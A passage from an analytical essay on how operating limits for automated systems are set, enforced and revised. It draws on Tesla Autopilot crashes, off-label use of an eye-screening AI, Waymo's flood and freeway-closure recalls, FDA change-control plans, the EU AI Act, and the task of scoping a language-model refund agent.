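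Three of these five fatal crashes happened on the types of road for which the maker had designed the system, and two happened on other types. The NTSB chose which crashes to investigate, so the five are not a representative sample, and even at Williston an inattentive driver might have hit the lorry without Autopilot. Blocking the system by road type would probably have helped in the two crashes with crossing lorries, but it cannot replace monitoring the driver. Ford's restriction is also partial, because the hands-on version of its system works on most roads with suitable lane markings, at up to 113 mph.

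### Why medicine leaves the choice to the clinician

US law on medical devices restricts manufacturers more than users. A company generally may not promote a device for a use that the FDA has not authorised. But the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act does not limit a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer a legally marketed device for any condition, within a legitimate relationship with a patient. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court described off-label use as an accepted and necessary result of regulating devices without directly interfering in medical practice.

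The restriction on companies has loosened somewhat. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned a drug salesman's conviction for truthful statements about off-label uses, citing free speech. FDA guidance from 2025 describes how firms may give clinicians scientific information about off-label uses.

The best argument for clinicians' discretion is that trials often exclude children, pregnant women and patients with several illnesses, who still need treatment. A company must usually pay for a new study to widen a label, and it has little reason to do so for a small group of patients, so labels can lag behind the evidence by years. The clinician knows the patient and the alternatives, and sometimes there is no other treatment.

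A trial by Wolf and colleagues (2024) used LumineticsCore in people with diabetes aged 8 to 21, all below the label's minimum age. Everyone offered the automated test at the clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist in the usual way. An earlier study of the system's accuracy in young people found a sensitivity of about 86%, but it included so few cases of disease that the 95% confidence interval ran from 42% to almost 100%. Following the age limit would have left many of the trial's patients unexamined, although there was only weak evidence about how often the system misses disease in people their age.

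Evidence from drug prescribing suggests that discretion works well only when good evidence supports the off-label use. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) estimated that 21% of prescriptions for common drugs in US doctors' offices were off-label, and that 73% of those had little or no scientific support. Among about 46,000 patients in Quebec, Eguale and colleagues (2016) recorded 12.5 adverse events per 10,000 person-months for approved uses, 13.2 for off-label uses with strong evidence, and 21.7 for off-label uses without it. Patients who receive off-label drugs may already be sicker, which could explain part of the difference. But the pattern fits the view that validation matters more than the label, and that labels often don't match what has been validated.

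### When no clinician reads the result

Off-label discretion relies on a clinician's judgement. With LumineticsCore, a doctor can judge whether a particular 19-year-old should have the test, but no doctor at the clinic reads the photographs. A doctor can often see when a patient reacts badly to a drug and stop it, but if the software misses retinopathy, the result looks like any other negative result, and nobody may notice the mistake until the next annual test.

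The case for discretion therefore supports letting doctors choose which patients to test, but not trusting the output. A doctor who knowingly tests someone outside the label could also have a specialist read the photographs, or treat a negative result as provisional. This makes automation less convenient, but the doctor is then making a medical judgement. If a receptionist tests everyone who has diabetes, no one has exercised the discretion that the law protects, so blocking patients whose recorded age is outside the labelled range would not restrict anyone's professional freedom.

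Professional opinion is divided on whether the limits should bind users. Smith and Ives (2025), in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, asked 42 people in Britain, mostly patients and health professionals, about possible rules for clinicians, including one that they use an AI system only for the purpose its makers designed it for. Some respondents thought this rule would stifle innovation, and one pointed to doctors who prescribe diabetes drugs for weight loss. Others wanted clinicians to keep to the designed use because it was the use most likely to have been evaluated. Respondents also disagreed about responsibility. One wanted it to lie with the hospital, and another thought it unfair to blame a clinician for a system that acts independently. Smith and Ives describe the survey as a pilot and do not claim it is representative, so it is evidence that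 people disagree but not of how many take each side.

Proposals on liability often use the label to divide responsibility between a system's creator and the clinic. Abràmoff, who founded the company behind LumineticsCore, and colleagues argued in 2020 that the creator of an autonomous system should assume liability for harm from its output if the clinic uses it properly and on-label. The American Medical Association has also called for developers of autonomous systems to accept liability for misdiagnosis. Off-label use shifts the risk towards the clinic. Baroudi, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, warn that a provider whose off-label use of a device harms a patient can be legally responsible. They add that the liability of doctors who receive unusual recommendations from AI needs much more study.

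This arrangement gives clinics a good reason to read the label and the company an incentive to keep it narrow. It is unfair to the clinic if the label is vague, as many of the radiology statements were. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, cover software and take account of how people can reasonably be expected to use it. A maker that knows clinics routinely test teenagers may find it harder to rely on the label's age limit.

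### Making the domain a condition of permission

For vehicles that drive themselves, several legal systems place the duty on the company.

| Rules | How they state the limits | Who must keep to them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's driverless deployment permits | The manufacturer declares the domain in its application | The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle cannot drive itself outside it |
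| UN Regulation No. 157 | The regulation sets the type of road and other conditions | The system must not activate unless the conditions hold |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The authorisation specifies locations and circumstances | An authorised company answers for how the vehicle drives itself |

California's 2018 rules also require the manufacturer to identify common conditions, such as fog or wet roads, that the vehicle can't handle, and to certify that it will not drive itself in them. The manufacturer must describe what the vehicle does if it leaves its domain anyway. The state can suspend or revoke the permit. These rules are close to what the NTSB wanted for Level 2 systems, but they don't apply to those systems because California's legal definition of an autonomous vehicle excludes any that need a person to supervise. A Tesla on Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can therefore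 drive without the permit and declared domain that a Waymo robotaxi needs on the same street.

The certificate makes the company responsible if its car drives itself into floodwater, but it does not make the flood any easier to detect.

Under UN Regulation No. 157, a Level 3 lane-keeping system may activate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions, and only if the weather and other conditions allow. Regulation No. 171, which has applied to Level 2 systems since 2024, keeps the driver responsible but requires the manufacturer to define the system's boundaries and the car to monitor the driver's engagement.

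In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general. It would require manufacturers to support their claims with a safety case and monitor vehicles in service. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations was due to vote on it in June. New UN regulations take at least six months to enter into force, so No. 157 is still the main example of a domain limit in operation. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of seeking approval before sale.

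Britain's Act goes furthest in separating the roles. A vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally in the locations and circumstances for which it is authorised. While an authorised feature is driving, the person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives. This immunity ends when the time allowed for responding to a request to take over runs out. The Act also restricts promotion, much as medical-device law does, by making it an offence to market a vehicle in a way that is likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. These rules are largely untested because the government does not plan to implement the full scheme until the second half of 2027.

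### Who takes the blame, and what a block costs

Critics say that a limit stated only in the instructions mainly protects the company. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over. Tesla's response to the Mountain View crash fits this description fairly well. The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* reports that the company said the crash could have happened only if Huang was not paying attention. Yet Autopilot had steered towards the same area days before, and Huang had told relatives that it had done so several times.

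That history could also count against Huang, who knew about the fault and still relied on the system. The criticism is strongest where the maker could easily have enforced the limit and the user was likely to ignore it. Autopilot's road-type limit met both conditions, at least after Williston. The criticism is much weaker for a limit that only a person can check, such as whether a patient has noticed floaters.

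Limits stated in a manual do not always protect the maker in court. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A Tesla on Autopilot had run through a junction and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked car. The driver had his foot on the accelerator and was reaching for a phone he had dropped. The jury assigned him 67% of the responsibility and Tesla 33%, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. One verdict does not set a general rule, but it gives makers a financial reason to reconsider limits that their systems do not enforce.

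The main reply is that blocks remove benefits too. Brown's family did not blame the car, and Fortune quotes their warning that "zero tolerance for deaths would totally stop innovation and improvements". Suppose people would drive $M$ million miles with a feature outside its domain, and that a block makes them drive those miles themselves. Then

$$\text{crashes avoided} = M\,(r_{\text{feature}} - r_{\text{driver}})$$

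where each $r$ is a crash rate per million miles on those roads. With invented figures, if $M$ is 100, the rate with the feature is 1.5 and the rate without it is 1.2, the block prevents 30 crashes. If the rate with the feature is only 1.0, the block causes 20.

A maker needs evidence from roads outside a feature's domain before it can claim that blocking the feature there would cause more deaths. If it has that evidence, it should widen the domain and let a regulator examine the data. It is hard to accept a company's claim that a feature protects people on roads where the company tells them in the manual not to use it.

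Consent is another reason to allow drivers less discretion than doctors. A patient can agree to an off-label test after hearing about the risks. The three people who died in the Ford crashes were all in other cars, and none of them had been asked to accept the risk.

A block can allow exceptions. Eye-screening software could ask for the patient's age and let a doctor override the age limit after recording a reason and arranging a second reading. That would preserve the benefit found in the trial of young patients while stopping staff from exceeding the limit by accident. An override makes less sense for a driver on a highway with cross traffic, who can steer the car manually instead.

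## Changing the limits after failures or new evidence

Premise 6 of the argument for conditional authority is that whoever sets the limits revises them in response to evidence. Revisions usually follow a failure, which makes it important to know whether the system was operating inside or outside its limits when it failed.

Suppose the shuttle hits a bollard on a wet evening. The operator sees wet leaves on the road in the recording, says that nobody designed the shuttle for wet leaves, and adds them to the list of exclusions. A month later the shuttle clips the open door of a delivery van, and the operator excludes open van doors. After a few years of this, the operator can report that no shuttle has ever failed inside its operational design domain. The operator could say this however often the shuttles crashed, because it excludes the conditions of each failure afterwards, so the town can't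 use the claim to predict whether the next trip will be safe.

SAE International defines an operational design domain as the conditions a system is designed to handle. This makes it easy to exclude conditions from the domain after a crash, because the crash can always be cited as proof that the engineers had not designed the system for them.

Even a revision made in good faith can make a system's record look better than it should. Suppose the shuttle has 10 failures in a million hours, and the operator finds that 4 of them happened in rain at dusk near a bus stop, conditions that accounted for 20,000 hours. The operator excludes all 20,000 hours, including the many without a failure. That leaves 6 failures in 980,000 hours, or about 6.1 per million instead of 10. But the operator chose the exclusion by looking at where the failures fell, so part of the improvement may be luck, and only hours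 driven after the change can show whether the new limit helps.

To remedy this, the operator should record the limits, with a date, before each trip and judge any failure against the version in force at the time. It should also count exits as part of the system's performance, so that the published failure rate covers all hours of operation and doesn't change when a crash is reclassified as an exit. In the earlier example with invented figures, that rate was 5.0 failures per million hours, compared with 2.9 inside the envelope. The operator may still tighten the limits after a crash, and often should, but the new limits apply only to later trips.

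An operator could try to avoid this by setting very narrow limits in advance, so that almost any trouble counts as being outside them. The hours spent outside the limits and the number of refused trips would then rise, and the town would see both.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 automated driving systems and estimated that all of them had the defect.

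In Waymo's description of the defect, the car "may slow but not stop" on faster roads after it detects such a lane. Premise 3, that something detects the exit in time, therefore seems to have held, and premise 4, that something safer takes over, failed. The word "potentially" leaves some doubt, because the car may have detected water without being able to judge its depth. But the system still had to respond when it was unsure, and on a fast road it slowed down and carried on. Better flood detection alone would not have corrected that response. Waymo left the report's field for the cause blank. One possible reason the car didn't stop is that a stopped car on a fast road may be hit from behind, though that is a guess.

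It is hard to decide whether the car left its operational design domain. Waymo wrote that it responded by excluding "additional operating conditions" with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. That suggests its earlier limits had allowed the car on that road in that weather, which would make this a failure inside the domain. Waymo could reply that no engineer designs a robotaxi for water it can't cross, so the car left its domain when it reached the water. On that view, the car detected the exit and then responded badly. If exits count as part of performance, the event goes on Waymo's record either way, and nobody has to settle the question before acting on it.

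The same day, Waymo narrowed what it calls the "approved scope of operation". It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places where flooding was more likely. Four days later, its safety board decided on the recall. Waymo could move this quickly because it owns all the cars.

One weakness of the new limit was that it depended on someone predicting where water would collect, whereas the car could sense water on the road ahead. Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026) reports that a storm hit Atlanta on 20 May and another empty Waymo car got stuck in a flooded road. According to The Next Web, the flooding began before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning, watch or advisory, and Waymo's weather monitoring relied partly on official alerts. Waymo gave AJC (2026) a similar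 explanation, citing the "unpredicted and rapid nature of this storm". One of that newspaper's videographers was in a Waymo that got stuck three times, which turned a 20-minute commute into two and a half hours.

Waymo suspended its Atlanta service for about a week. In San Antonio, it brought the cars back in stages. At one point in May, they were driving themselves again but not yet carrying customers, according to TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* (2026).

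A final remedy does not seem to have followed. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter to Waymo dated 11 May, lists the remedy as not supplied and requires an amended report describing it. No such report is in the public record as of early December. Waymo may have improved the software without filing one, but in November it was still dealing with floods largely by withdrawing cars. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) reports that, according to Waymo, the company had tracked the storm and cut its fleet in advance. Its cars still caused the jams that led to that day's pause.

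### Freeways closed, reopened and closed again

During the same months, Waymo was trying to stop its cars from driving into freeway construction zones. This time it narrowed the limits, repaired the software and then widened the limits again.

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What happened to the limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, six times in all | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them |
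| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | | Waymo installed new software and began to resume freeway service on 25 June |
| 1 October to 9 November | Entered closed freeway lanes eleven more times | |
| 11 November | | California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways |
| By 17 November | | Waymo stopped freeway service nationwide |

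The June recall covered 3,871 systems. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), in Waymo's amended version of 2 July, says that the cars had failed to recognise construction zones, given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The new software recognises the zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also changed how it identifies planned closures in advance and gave its remote staff more ability to help.

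An outsider could learn little from this about whether reopening was safe. In the version it sent NHTSA on 17 June, Waymo promised only "software improvements" and operational protocols. The July version describes those improvements and gives the dates. It does not include the number of closures on which Waymo tested the software, how often the old and new software drove into them, or what result the company required before it reopened the freeways. Waymo may have had good evidence on all of this, but the public had only a description of the repair, which is much weaker evidence than test results.

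Waymo's cars then began entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight such events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, based on the new recall documents. None caused a collision or an injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that the driverless freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a spokesman saying that the latest incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions. A separate incident, in which a Waymo car apparently tried to get past police who were slowing traffic, also contributed to the department's order.

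The June software may have made a difference despite these events. Waymo reported 13 entries into closures in April and May and 11 in October and November, but comparing the two periods would require knowing how many closures its cars encountered in each. Any future reopening should also be judged by encounters with closures, since miles on an open freeway provide very little evidence of how the cars handle cones. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without an entry to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures.

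In practice it would need more, because the encounters are not independent. Seven cars made the same kind of mistake on 18 May. If 3,000 encounters took place at only 30 different closures, they would be closer to 30 independent tests than to 3,000.

Before reopening California freeways to Waymo, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway hazards, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the company. The department should set a number for "reliably" before it sees Waymo's results. Waymo acknowledges in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) that its own remedy is unfinished.

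Waymo's school bus recall is another reason to ask for test results after a repair. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing. By the time Waymo filed the report, every affected car had the new software. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that software had failed, because, according to Claims Journal, most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

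### Opening new conditions in stages

An operator can also widen its limits by plan, without a failure prompting the change. Operators usually add cities, roads or weather conditions in stages, starting each stage with a trained person behind the wheel. California follows this pattern by issuing separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and public service. Waymo opened freeways to the public in only five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

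The size of each stage should depend on the evidence from the last one. Suppose the shuttle's operator has run $n$ trips in thin snow with a safety driver and no failures. Suppose too that it began with no idea of the failure probability and treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance that the next $m$ trips also pass without a failure is then

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 1,000 clean trips, the chance of completing another 100 without a failure is about 91%. For another 1,000 it is 50%, and for another 10,000 it is 9%. The starting assumption is pessimistic because it treats a shuttle that nearly always fails as being as likely as one that hardly ever does. An operator with good simulator results could justify a less pessimistic one. But under any such assumption, a tenfold increase in operations relies on much more than the record so far. The formula also assumes that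 the new trips resemble the old ones, so it can't predict how the shuttle will perform in deep snow.

If the shuttle starts running in a new town, at night and in winter all in the same month, the operator will struggle to work out which change caused a failure. Adding one condition at a time makes the cause clearer but takes longer, and the operator still has to test combinations, such as low sun on a wet hill.

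A larger fleet also encounters rarer events, even if the written limits stay the same. Waymo's fleet almost doubled in roughly eight months to the 3,791 vehicles in the flood recall (Electrek, 2026), and the November recalls covered 4,488. One of Waymo's recent recalls followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer directing traffic, and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) links the company's growth to situations for which the cars have no script.

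### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

A medical-device company may want to retrain its software every few months, but a full regulatory review of every significant change would be slow. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

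The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three components:

- A description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- A modification protocol sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update, including the criteria the new version must meet.
- An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

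Suppose a company wants its eye-screening program to accept photographs from a second camera. Its plan might require 800 patients photographed with both cameras, a lower confidence limit of at least 80% for sensitivity, and a usable result for at least 90% of patients (the figures are invented). If the new version meets every criterion, the company can release it and update the label. If the new version gets a usable result for only 85% of patients, the company can't release it under the plan or lower the criterion to 84% after seeing the data.

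A plan may cover better performance, compatible new inputs such as another make of scanner, and some limited changes in use, such as using the device in a group of patients for whom the original data were too sparse. It may not give the device a new intended use, and the FDA expects most changes to stay within the existing indications. A company could not use a plan to turn a test for diabetic retinopathy into a test for glaucoma, however well the new test performed.

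The manufacturer and the FDA fix the standard before anyone knows the result, which is close to the remedy for the exit-or-failure problem. When Waymo resumed freeway service in June, no equivalent had been published. A robotaxi company and a regulator could agree in advance on how many closures the cars must handle, at how many sites and with how many errors at most, before driverless freeway service expands or resumes.

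The method has a loophole if a company can keep trying. Suppose an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If a company tests 20 inadequate versions, each on fresh patients, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

If engineers keep testing on the same patients, they gradually learn what suits those patients, so a sound protocol has to limit the number of attempts and withhold some test data from the engineers. A plan also can't help with a change that nobody foresaw. It might have covered a better response to floods, but only if someone at the company had already identified the problem.

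### Evidence goes out of date

Evidence can become outdated even when a system and its limits stay the same, as with the new school on the shuttle's route. This can also happen when a hospital buys a new scanner or begins to see older patients, or when a council repaints a junction.

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The pandemic had changed which patients were in the hospital and weakened the link between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the model raised too many false alarms (Finlayson et al., 2021, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*).

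Slower changes are harder to notice. Davis and colleagues (2017) built models to predict kidney injury among patients in US veterans' hospitals and tracked the models' performance over nine years of later admissions. The models stayed about as good at ranking patients by risk, but the predicted risks drifted away from the actual ones. This drift matters if doctors treat everyone above a fixed risk, and a hospital that monitored only the ranking would have missed it.

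Monitoring after release can correct this only if someone learns the right answers. With LumineticsCore, the retinopathy test, the obvious data can mislead. Specialists examine the patients whom the software refers, so a clinic can find out what share of its referrals were correct. If the software were as accurate as it was in the trial, and 10% of the clinic's patients had more than mild disease, that share would be about 51%.

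Suppose a change in the clinic's patients lowers the software's sensitivity from 87% to 70%, while its specificity stays the same. The share of correct referrals falls only to about 46%. It would fall to the same figure if the software stayed as accurate but the proportion of patients with the disease dropped from 10% to about 8%. From this figure alone, the clinic could not tell a harmless change from one that more than doubles the number of missed cases.

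To find out whether the software's sensitivity has fallen, the clinic has to check some of the patients whom the software cleared. About 1.5% of cleared patients have the disease at the original sensitivity, and about 3.5% do at the lower one. If specialists read the photographs of 500 cleared patients chosen at random, they should find about 8 missed cases if sensitivity is unchanged and 18 if it has fallen. That difference is enough to justify suspicion, though a small clinic might need a year to collect the sample and would do better to pool its results with other clinics.

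An automated car that drives through a closed lane and hits nobody may leave no public trace, so an operator that reviews only crashes and complaints will undercount such events. The operator could instead take the road authority's list of closures, find every car that passed one, and check what each car did.

### How fast should limits widen?

Narrow limits slow learning. If the shuttle stays in its depot whenever it snows, its operator gets no data on how it drives in snow. Kalra and Groves made a similar argument about self-driving cars in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND study. They compared allowing the cars when they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Earlier introduction saved more lives in most of the futures they modelled, partly because the cars replaced human drivers sooner and partly because experience on the road helped them improve.

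The argument depends on the cars being safer at the start. Nobody can establish that for a condition they have never tested, so the argument supports widening the limits where there is already some evidence, but not trying untested conditions with passengers. The learning benefit also depends on what the operator does with its failures. Whatever Waymo learned from its cars' errors around cones in Phoenix apparently did not prevent errors around cones near San Francisco a month later, although the two sets of errors may have had different causes.

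Wide limits can slow learning too, if they lead to a serious accident. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly because it concluded that Cruise had withheld information about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise's problems went well beyond the width of its domain, but the case shows that an operator can lose all chance to gather evidence.

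Operators can test with trained specialists behind the wheel instead of staying away or sending out empty cars. Potter reports that Waymo is still doing this on freeways. Such trips can provide much of the same information as trips in empty cars at lower risk, provided that the specialists stay alert. They cost more, and when a specialist intervenes, engineers have to use simulation to estimate what the car would have done otherwise. A hospital can similarly run a new version of its software on current scans while doctors continue to rely on their own readings.

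Who bears the risk matters as well as how large it is. Like the people in the other cars in the Ford crashes, a worker repairing a freeway behind a row of cones has not agreed to the risk, and benefits little from what a robotaxi company learns from a mistake there. For closed lanes, a specialist behind the wheel therefore seems well worth the extra cost until the company can show how often its cars stay out of them.

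## Whether limits can be stated for general-purpose AI models

The shuttle only drives, and LumineticsCore only examines photographs of eyes, so anyone writing their limits at least knows what kind of input to describe. A general-purpose AI model, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, accepts almost any typed request, and often pictures and files. That makes premise 2, that someone can state the envelope precisely, much harder to satisfy.

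Suppose an online shop uses such a model to handle refunds. The model can look up orders, reply to customers and pay refunds of up to €100 without asking anyone. Engineers call this software an agent because the model decides which tools to use and what to enter into them.

### A message has no list of attributes

Engineers can set a rainfall limit for an automated vehicle because rainfall can be measured. A customer's message has a measurable length and an identifiable language, but neither does much to predict whether the agent will handle it correctly. Whether the request is ambiguous and whether the shop's policy covers it matter more, but no instrument measures either. The taxonomy of vehicle operating conditions is incomplete, but customer messages have no agreed taxonomy at all.

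Suppose a customer writes that a kettle leaked, that her daughter burned her hand, and that she would like her money back. The order is 12 days old and cost €45, so it is well within any limit on age or price. But the message also describes a dangerous product, so a member of staff should see it. Enforcing a rule such as "no safety complaints" requires interpreting the message, usually with another language model that makes its own errors. The shuttle had a similar problem with the police officer at the broken traffic lights, but the refund agent has it with nearly every input. Out-of-distribution detection is unlikely to help, because a large model's training data probably contain plenty of text about kettles and burns.

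A language model also tends to keep answering when a request falls outside its intended use. A shuttle that depends on a map cannot drive far without one, but a language model deployed to handle refunds may well answer a question about import tax fluently.

### Errors that come and go

If a model's errors fell into recognisable groups, engineers could exclude those groups without a full list of attributes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether they do. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. The wording, objects or layout change within a family (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

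The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of the questions, the average fell to 86%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

Two ways of scoring repeated tries help to explain the drop. If a model has probability $p$ of answering a question correctly, and its tries are independent, then

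$$P(\text{right at least once in } k) = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad P(\text{right every time}) = p^k$$

Suppose two models both answer 90% of questions correctly on average. The first has a 90% chance of being right on every question. In four tries, it gets 99.99% of questions right at least once, but only 66% right all four times. The second is always right on nine-tenths of the questions and always wrong on the rest, so it scores 90% on both measures. Engineers could hope to find and exclude the questions the second model gets wrong, but that wouldn't work for the first model because it is equally likely to fail on any question.

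The best real models are closer to the first. The top five all scored 100% on the lenient measure for families, so none of them failed any family completely. Their failures varied between tries at the same question, or between close variants of it. This complicates the idea of model scope, the set of inputs on which a model is correct. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same question can fall inside that set on one try and outside it on the next. Engineers can at most look for groups of inputs on which the chance of a correct answer is high enough.

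Some such groups may exist. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. That share depends partly on how many questions had pictures, but a shop could reasonably decide on the basis of it not to let an agent judge damage from photographs.

Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam does not give an error rate for easy questions in general. Everyday requests are probably easier than the exam's questions. The exam also tested single answers, whereas an agent may have to get a long series of steps right.

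People's sense of difficulty is only a rough guide to where a model will fail. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgement, people correctly answered 87.2% of questions about relations, such as which object is closer, but only 71.3% of questions about distance thresholds, such as how many objects are near another. GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% and 85.6%, a drop about half as large. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is approximate.

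### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act mostly avoids the problem of describing inputs. Like the EU's medical device law, it starts from the use for which a provider (the company that develops a system or has it developed) offers the system. *Article 3* defines "intended purpose" much as the medical device law does, but it adds "the specific context and conditions of use" and also draws on the provider's technical documentation. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

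A system's purpose helps decide whether it counts as high-risk, a category with much heavier duties. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas that contain high-risk uses. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, they include employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. A high-risk system remains high-risk even when a person is involved in the decisions.

Limits based on intended use are awkward to apply to general-purpose AI systems. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, notes that the intended purpose of these systems can be harder to discern. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) propose treating a system's intended purpose as including high-risk uses if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use.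 Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it.

This resembles the ISO rule about a developer who writes only "rain". It would also remove much of the benefit of the contradictory disclaimers that van Leeuwen and colleagues found on radiology products. But the guidelines are a draft and would not be binding, and hard cases remain. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* asks whether all of ChatGPT would be high-risk, or only some clients' use of it, if OpenAI banned CV screening for everyone except a few valuable clients. The draft's general principles call for consistent limits, which suggests the exception could count against OpenAI, but they do not directly address such a case.

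*Article 26* of the Act also places duties on deployers, the organisations that use a system. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions for use and assign competent people to oversee the system. Where they control the input data, they must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, they must report it and suspend use. These duties go further than US device law, which leaves clinicians free to depart from the label.

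A deployer that changes a system's purpose can become its provider. Suppose a company turns a general chatbot, which its maker has not offered for any high-risk use, into a tool for ranking job applicants. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, the company takes on the provider's duties for that tool. The original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing.

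However, the original provider doesn't have to give this help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that ignores this limit must validate the tool itself, and Article 25 gives it no right to learn what the original provider knows about the tool's failures. This division of responsibility is fair because the original provider never offered the system for this use, but applicants may face a tool whose new provider knows little about it.

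Most of this is not yet in force. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. The table draws on the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the provision that sets the dates.

| Part of the Act | Start date | In force in early December 2026? |
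| --- | --- | --- |
| Definitions in Article 3 | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Articles 25 and 26, for high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | No |
| Articles 25 and 26, for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 | No |

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

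The refund agent probably falls outside all eight areas in Annex III, so Articles 25 and 26 would not apply to it even in 2028 unless the shop gave it a different purpose. The shop still needs to decide what the agent may do alone, and could set limits for the application as a whole, for the agent's actions, or for each type of task.

### An envelope for the application

SAE International assigns an operational design domain to each driving feature and not to the whole car. By the same reasoning, the envelope would belong to the refund agent and not to the model underneath. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes the companies that provide a model, fine-tune it, integrate it into a product and deploy the result. The integrator and the deployer are best placed to write this envelope, because they know the job. A first draft might read:

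- The agent handles requests for money back on a single order from this shop.
- The shop delivered the order within the last 30 days.
- The customer has logged in and writes in English or German.
- The refund is no more than €100.
- The message does not mention injury, fraud or legal action.
- Everything else goes to staff.

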